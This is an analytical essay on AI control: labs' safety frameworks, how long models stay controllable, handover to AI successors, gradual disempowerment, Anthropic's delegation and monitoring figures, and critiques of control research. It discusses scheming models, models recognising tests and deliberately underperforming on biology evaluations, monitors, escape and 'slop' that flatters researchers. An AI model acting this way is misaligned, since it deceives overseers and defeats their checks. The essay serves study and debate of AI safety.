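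In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI says that during research it relies heavily on isolation because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment". As a model gets broader access in deployment, the company depends more on alignment and on other controls within the product. This is understandable, because a model cut off from the internet would be useless to most customers. But OpenAI is then relying more on alignment, which it is less able to verify, when the model has more opportunities to do harm.

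OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training, which means arguing that a model is safe before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do once trained.

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, cover *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, isolating the systems they train in, and automatically pausing a training run if monitors detect a serious problem. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

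OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. This comes close to marking the limit of control, because a developer that can no longer trust its evidence has met half of what makes a model uncontrollable. Such a limit may soon be used, since OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

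Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also relied more on argument and review than on a fixed limit. In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set alert thresholds. If a model reached one, the company's governance bodies would review a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes both documents. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports rate overall risk. These ratings can show that the danger is growing, but they don't identify a model the company could no longer control.

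Controllability depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so a case-by-case argument has an advantage over a fixed threshold. Its disadvantage is that the company writes the argument itself, usually when it already wants to go ahead.

### How long the controllable period would last

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that if developers improve their models as fast as they can, the time between the first transformatively useful model and the first uncontrollable one is reasonably likely to be too short, perhaps six months or a year. A model that speeds up research thirtyfold can also speed up research on its own successor. Six months at that rate would equal 15 years of progress at the old pace, if every part of the work sped up equally.

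The amount of safety research a developer could do in that time depends heavily on preparation. If it spent three months of a six-month period on setup, it would complete only 7.5 of the 30 years of research in the timing example. If it had set up its safeguards in advance, it would complete 15. In a one-year period with three months of setup, it would complete 22.5.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris give several reasons to hope for a longer period. Many important uses of AI don't require a wildly superhuman model, so the main reason to build one soon would be that somebody else was doing so. Leading developers could use their lead to delay building one. They could also have useful models evaluate risks and help governments enforce restrictions, which might delay competitors. Greenblatt and Shlegeris find it plausible that these measures could hold off uncontrollable AI for at least several years,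 and think that wildly superintelligent systems could be delayed for decades. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the main danger comes from those later systems, so extra time would help only if developers used it to make those systems safe.

According to Shlegeris, some other people worried about AI think nobody should build or deploy a model that is very capable and plausibly misaligned. He accepts that this is more cautious than control, but thinks control is much more achievable in the political situation he expects. The disagreement is partly about what companies will do. He thinks they are unlikely to stop now, as the more cautious plan requires, but control still requires them to stop later, when the models are more valuable and a competitor may be close behind.

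OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some support to both sides. The company accepted delays, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown to let safeguards catch up. When the controllable period ends, no safeguards could catch up, and the company would have to stop without knowing when it could restart.

thezvi doubts that OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough if it mattered most. He also points out that OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above Critical to test for. Since GPT-6 Astra had already reached that level, a much more capable successor would get the same rating, and the scale would give no warning that the controllable period was ending.

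Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped that control evaluations would provide the warning, because developers can measure control more easily than alignment. But they also say these evaluations stop working on sufficiently capable models, so the warning becomes less reliable as the developer gets closer to needing it. A developer would therefore have to stop once it could no longer confidently measure a model's abilities, which might be well before the model was uncontrollable.

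Measuring a model's capabilities is already difficult in some fields. OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. A third group, SecureBio, found a mixture of improvements and declines. In thezvi's view, the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The tests may instead have measured different things, but OpenAI released the model before this was resolved.

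## Ceding control without any scheming

A developer can keep its models controlled and still end up with little say over what its own company does. The control property doesn't limit how many decisions people leave to a model or require anyone to understand those decisions. People can give up control this way on purpose or without meaning to.

### Handing over on purpose

In his Redwood Research essay on threats, Greenblatt treats control of AI as temporary. Controlled models do safety research until the developer can build an AI that is "just capable enough to obsolete us" and hopefully trustworthy. The developer then hands over to that AI, which would be better than people at safety research without being wildly superhuman, and would take over the job of making later models safe.

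Control no longer holds once a developer lets a model run safety research with nobody checking it. The model could probably cause a catastrophe if it tried, so the developer has to rely on it not trying, which requires much stronger evidence than relying on control does.

Suppose that before the handover there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and the safety measures limit the chance of catastrophe to 5% if it is. The overall risk is then 1%. After the handover, the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model could rise to nearly 100%. To keep the overall risk at 1%, the developer would then have to be 99% sure that the new model was not scheming.

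If the developer also started at 20% for the new model, it would need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a trustworthy model as from a schemer. Such evidence would be hard to get from behavioural tests. If trustworthy models passed each test 99% of the time and schemers 95% of the time, the new model would have to pass 78 independent tests in a row. And the tests would not really be independent, because a schemer that knew how to pass one would probably pass the others.

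The successor also needs qualities beyond not scheming. In the comments on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), a defender of the handover plan wrote that the successor should not conspire against people, should pursue their interests in hard, open-ended tasks, and should be competent and wise. Another commenter was nervous about some of the proposed ways to establish this. The ones that might justify ending monitoring seemed to require the most further research.

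In a deliberate handover, unlike an AI takeover, people choose to give up control, but those people may be a few executives at one company, while everybody else bears the risk without having agreed to it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus counts giving up control as one way of losing it. The executives' choice may also be less free than it looks if the models they are replacing wrote most of the evidence they are given.

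Whether people could take back control matters more than whether they gave it up deliberately. To take it back, they would have to notice that something was wrong, be able to stop the AI, and still know how to do the research themselves. A company could keep a working off switch and still lose the other two abilities within a few years. Taking back control would be even harder once the AI had trained its own successor by methods that no person understood.

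Carlsmith's account of solving the alignment problem doesn't require handing control to AI. He considers the problem solved if people avoid a harmful AI takeover, build superintelligent AI agents, and get the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. People could meet this standard by only ever controlling the agents. He explicitly doesn't count handing civilisation to a superintelligence that people trust without limit among the benefits.

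He regards letting AIs take over, while trying to ensure that they do it harmlessly, as an extremely risky last resort. If nobody could correct the AI afterwards, its developer would have to foresee every problem. But he wonders whether a good future needs that much foresight, because people never had that much control over the future anyway.

Greenblatt's handover is much more modest than the one Carlsmith warns about, since it passes research to an AI only slightly more capable than people. But Carlsmith also points out that how good an AI's motives need to be depends on its circumstances. A model trustworthy enough to run a research programme this year may not be trustworthy enough to run the company's security as well next year. A developer could allow for this by making the handover expire unless people renewed it, but that would work only if they could still refuse to renew it.

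### Losing influence little by little

People can also lose control without anyone deciding that they should. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as the institutions around them come to depend on them less. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, economies, states and cultures could each stop following human preferences because of the incentives they face. People would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

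A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. If AI systems then take over most paid jobs, and the revenue comes from taxing a few companies that run them, the government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Other incentives may offset the ones in this argument. For example, people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how far disempowerment has gone, preventing AI from having excessive influence, and strengthening human influence. The estimates seem particularly useful, because without them it would be hard to tell a decline in human influence from an ordinary change in the economy.

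Gradual disempowerment and diffuse failures both build up through many small steps, but only a diffuse failure requires a model that acts against its developer. A model that replaces a payroll department has done nothing bad by Greenblatt's standard, because an aligned model would have done the same work when asked.

For the same reason, retraining wouldn't help. A model that does good work on request already behaves as well as an aligned one would, and its users approve of each step.

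A developer could still add "people lose their influence over government" to its list of unacceptable outcomes, but this would achieve very little because the outcome would depend on thousands of employers, several AI companies and the laws of many countries. If its chance were 30% whether the developer's model worked honestly, attacked or did nothing, no safety measure at that company could lower it to 1%. The model would count as uncontrolled because of events it had almost no part in.

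Chin and colleagues also discuss Bales (2024), who describes ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could dominate them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Control research mainly addresses domination. AI systems could come to play the key role simply because people kept asking them to.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

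Chin and colleagues propose a definition of control that covers these cases. Under this definition, people are in control when they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and can reliably achieve them. People don't control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever they do, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably.

Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control must be able to choose goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The loop needs enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way, a property the cybernetics researcher Ashby called *requisite variety*. Finally, the people and systems that do the work must have compatible goals.

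Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. AI-generated fake evidence might overwhelm the courts, or a company might cut its staff because it wrongly believes AI could replace them. People also don't need direct control over AI systems as long as they can still reliably get what they care about.

The definition has weaknesses. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goals, so a company could count as in control by setting only goals its AI already meets. They count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, but someone still has to judge which goals are productive. Their definition is also very broad. They acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has long been possible, and a business that regularly misses its sales targets might count as having lost control.

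### A laboratory that passes one definition and fails the other

Suppose an AI laboratory decides that three outcomes are unacceptable: a model's weights leave the company, a copy runs without monitoring, or the laboratory releases a dangerous new model. It accepts up to a 1% chance that its research model could cause any of these. A monitor checks the model's every action, and an outside team of people repeats the safety tests by hand before each release. A red team estimates that the model's best attack would have a 0.5% chance of success, including an allowance for errors in the evaluation, so the model is controlled. Suppose it also isn't scheming.

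In the first year, the model proposes 40 experiments a week. Ten senior researchers read all of them and turn down a quarter. By the third year it proposes 4,000 a week, and the same ten people read 80 of them, or 2%. They turn down almost none, because the proposals are usually good and the researchers no longer know enough about the whole programme to object.

In January of that year, the directors decide that half of the laboratory's computing power should go to safety research by December, up from 10%. In December the model reports that the share has reached 50%. An auditor reads a random sample of the experiments and estimates that the real share is about 15%.

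The model hid nothing. Its reviewers had approved loose uses of the word "safety" for two years, so it kept using the word that way and explained each label in proposals that nobody read. The directors ordered it to stop the mislabelled experiments, but then learned that much of the laboratory's other work depended on them. Nobody on the staff could tell which experiments were safe to stop, so the directors gave up.

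| What being in control requires | The laboratory in its third year |
|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | The directors can announce a goal, but had to abandon this one |
| A loop of sensing, deciding and acting | They learned of the shortfall after eleven months, from an outsider |
| Enough capacity | Ten people read 2% of the proposals |
| Goals that fit together | The model met the target as labelled, but the directors wanted the research |

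The laboratory meets Redwood Research's definition of control but not the one Chin and colleagues propose. The directors could easily switch the model off, but that would only end the research they wanted to redirect.

A sceptic could fairly call this bad management, since companies lost track of their own projects long before they used AI. AI makes the problem much harder to avoid, because ten people can't read 4,000 proposals a week however well their company is run. How long the problem lasts also matters, because if the directors could hire 40 researchers and understand the programme again within six months, they would have lost control only temporarily.

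The example also depends on the outside team. Without it, a scheming model could use the unread research to sabotage the next release, and the laboratory would probably not have control under either definition. A developer that stops understanding the work therefore tends to weaken its control in the technical sense too, unless it adds a check somewhere else.

### How much research Anthropic delegates to Claude

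Real companies publish little about how much they delegate. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, and the share had been under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

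Anthropic made the measurement itself by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated the work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, at which the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so about two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found none at AL5.

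This is good evidence that Anthropic is delegating quickly, but it doesn't by itself show that the company has lost control. A person supervises all the work that Claude leads, but "supervises" could mean checking every result or skimming a summary, and it would also cover the ten researchers in the invented laboratory.

AI's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the important decisions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, outside reviewers concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

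Those reviewers were from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

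Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

METR and Anthropic may also disagree about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Even a company that measures how much it delegates to AI may have trouble recognising when it has delegated more than it planned.

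Anthropic monitors its agents much as control researchers recommend. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. In more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

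This kind of monitoring can stop harmful actions even if staff have little idea where the research is going. To judge whether people at Anthropic are still in control in Chin and colleagues' sense, it would help to know how often supervisors overrule Claude and whether their teams could continue the work without it.

### Wrong answers from honest models

A misunderstanding ruined a budget plan in the invented laboratory. Wentworth worries about similar mistakes in research on making superintelligent AI safe. He argues that control research addresses only a small part of the danger from AI, because it focuses on scheming by the first transformatively useful models. He expects later, much stronger systems to be the ones that kill people or permanently disempower them.

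On this view, the early models matter mostly because companies will ask them how to make later ones safe. In the outcome Wentworth considers typical, the model's answer is "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. It wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem, builds the stronger system, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

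Further checks might not catch errors in the model's proposal. The model might flatter its researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. If they asked it to attack its own proposal, it might produce convincing reasoning with a subtle but fatal flaw. Its answer could still be wrong even if somebody examined the model and concluded that it wasn't scheming.

A reply in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that the same AI could produce real breakthroughs in other fields and slop about alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, and where work is hard to check, evaluators make predictable mistakes, so training selects for answers that exploit them. A company that also uses its models on problems with checkable answers could therefore be wrong to expect that it would spot the slop.

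Slop could also lead to the handover that Greenblatt wants to avoid. The company would choose its successor freely, mistakenly believing it had strong evidence. This could happen even if the model that produced the evidence had been controlled throughout.

### How control researchers reply

Shlegeris accepted Wentworth's post as a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but found it very unconvincing as an argument that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that preventing early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good, and that sceptics have to show why anyone should ignore it. He also raised the possibility that escaped AIs could push developers into building uncontrollable systems they would otherwise have avoided. He acknowledged that he hadn't justified a numerical estimate of the problem's importance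 in detail.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as control research. Shlegeris includes getting useful research out of scheming models, which he hoped to study more. He would also like people to work on doing this with models that aren't scheming, but as a separate subject, because he thinks it needs somewhat different techniques. Redwood Research's original essay likewise claimed only that control would reduce the risk of intentional subversion by early transformatively useful models. Shlegeris suggested that control would probably also reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted the phrase was vague.

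A defender of the handover plan gave a more ambitious reply, arguing that early models don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence. They only have to help people build a successor that is trustworthy and somewhat more capable than human safety researchers, which might not require whole new fields of research. That task is considerably easier, but the developer still has to judge whether the successor is trustworthy, and slop could mislead the developer about that too.

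Another commenter put made-up numbers on Wentworth's argument. If people have to survive both the early models and the later ones, then

P(survival) = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

With an early risk of 10% and a later risk of 99%, the chance of survival is 0.9%. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the early risk to 5%, and a billion spent on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%. The spending on control would raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, and the spending on alignment would raise it to 1.8%.

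The commenter concluded that both were worth the money, so the model was not really a case against control research. But money spent on alignment achieves 18 times as much in this example, which supports Wentworth's claim about priorities. The result depends on the later risk being so high. If both risks were 10% and a billion dollars could halve either, the two investments would be worth the same.

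Some critics think control might even make things worse, because companies could use its techniques for getting useful work out of AI to build superintelligence sooner rather than to make it safe. This concern seems realistic given Anthropic's figures for a sample week in July, when about 12% of the computing power behind its AI-driven research went to safety. The company says this count is conservative, because it counted work as capability if it helped safety and capability equally. A defender of control replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

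Another critic feared that control would prevent small disasters that might otherwise have alarmed people about alignment. A reply pointed out that the same is true of most alignment research, and control might also catch a model misbehaving, which would itself alarm people. The worry is stronger when applied to how much work companies delegate to models. A company that goes two years without an incident has good reason to give its models more work and read less of it, and the control measures would be much of the reason there were no incidents.

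Eight months after his post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't yet debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

The reply that unintended errors are outside control's scope is a good defence of the research field, which was never meant to make models' answers correct. It is less help to a developer deciding whether to act on a model's safety research. A wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the model produced it on purpose, so people have to check the research as well as the model.
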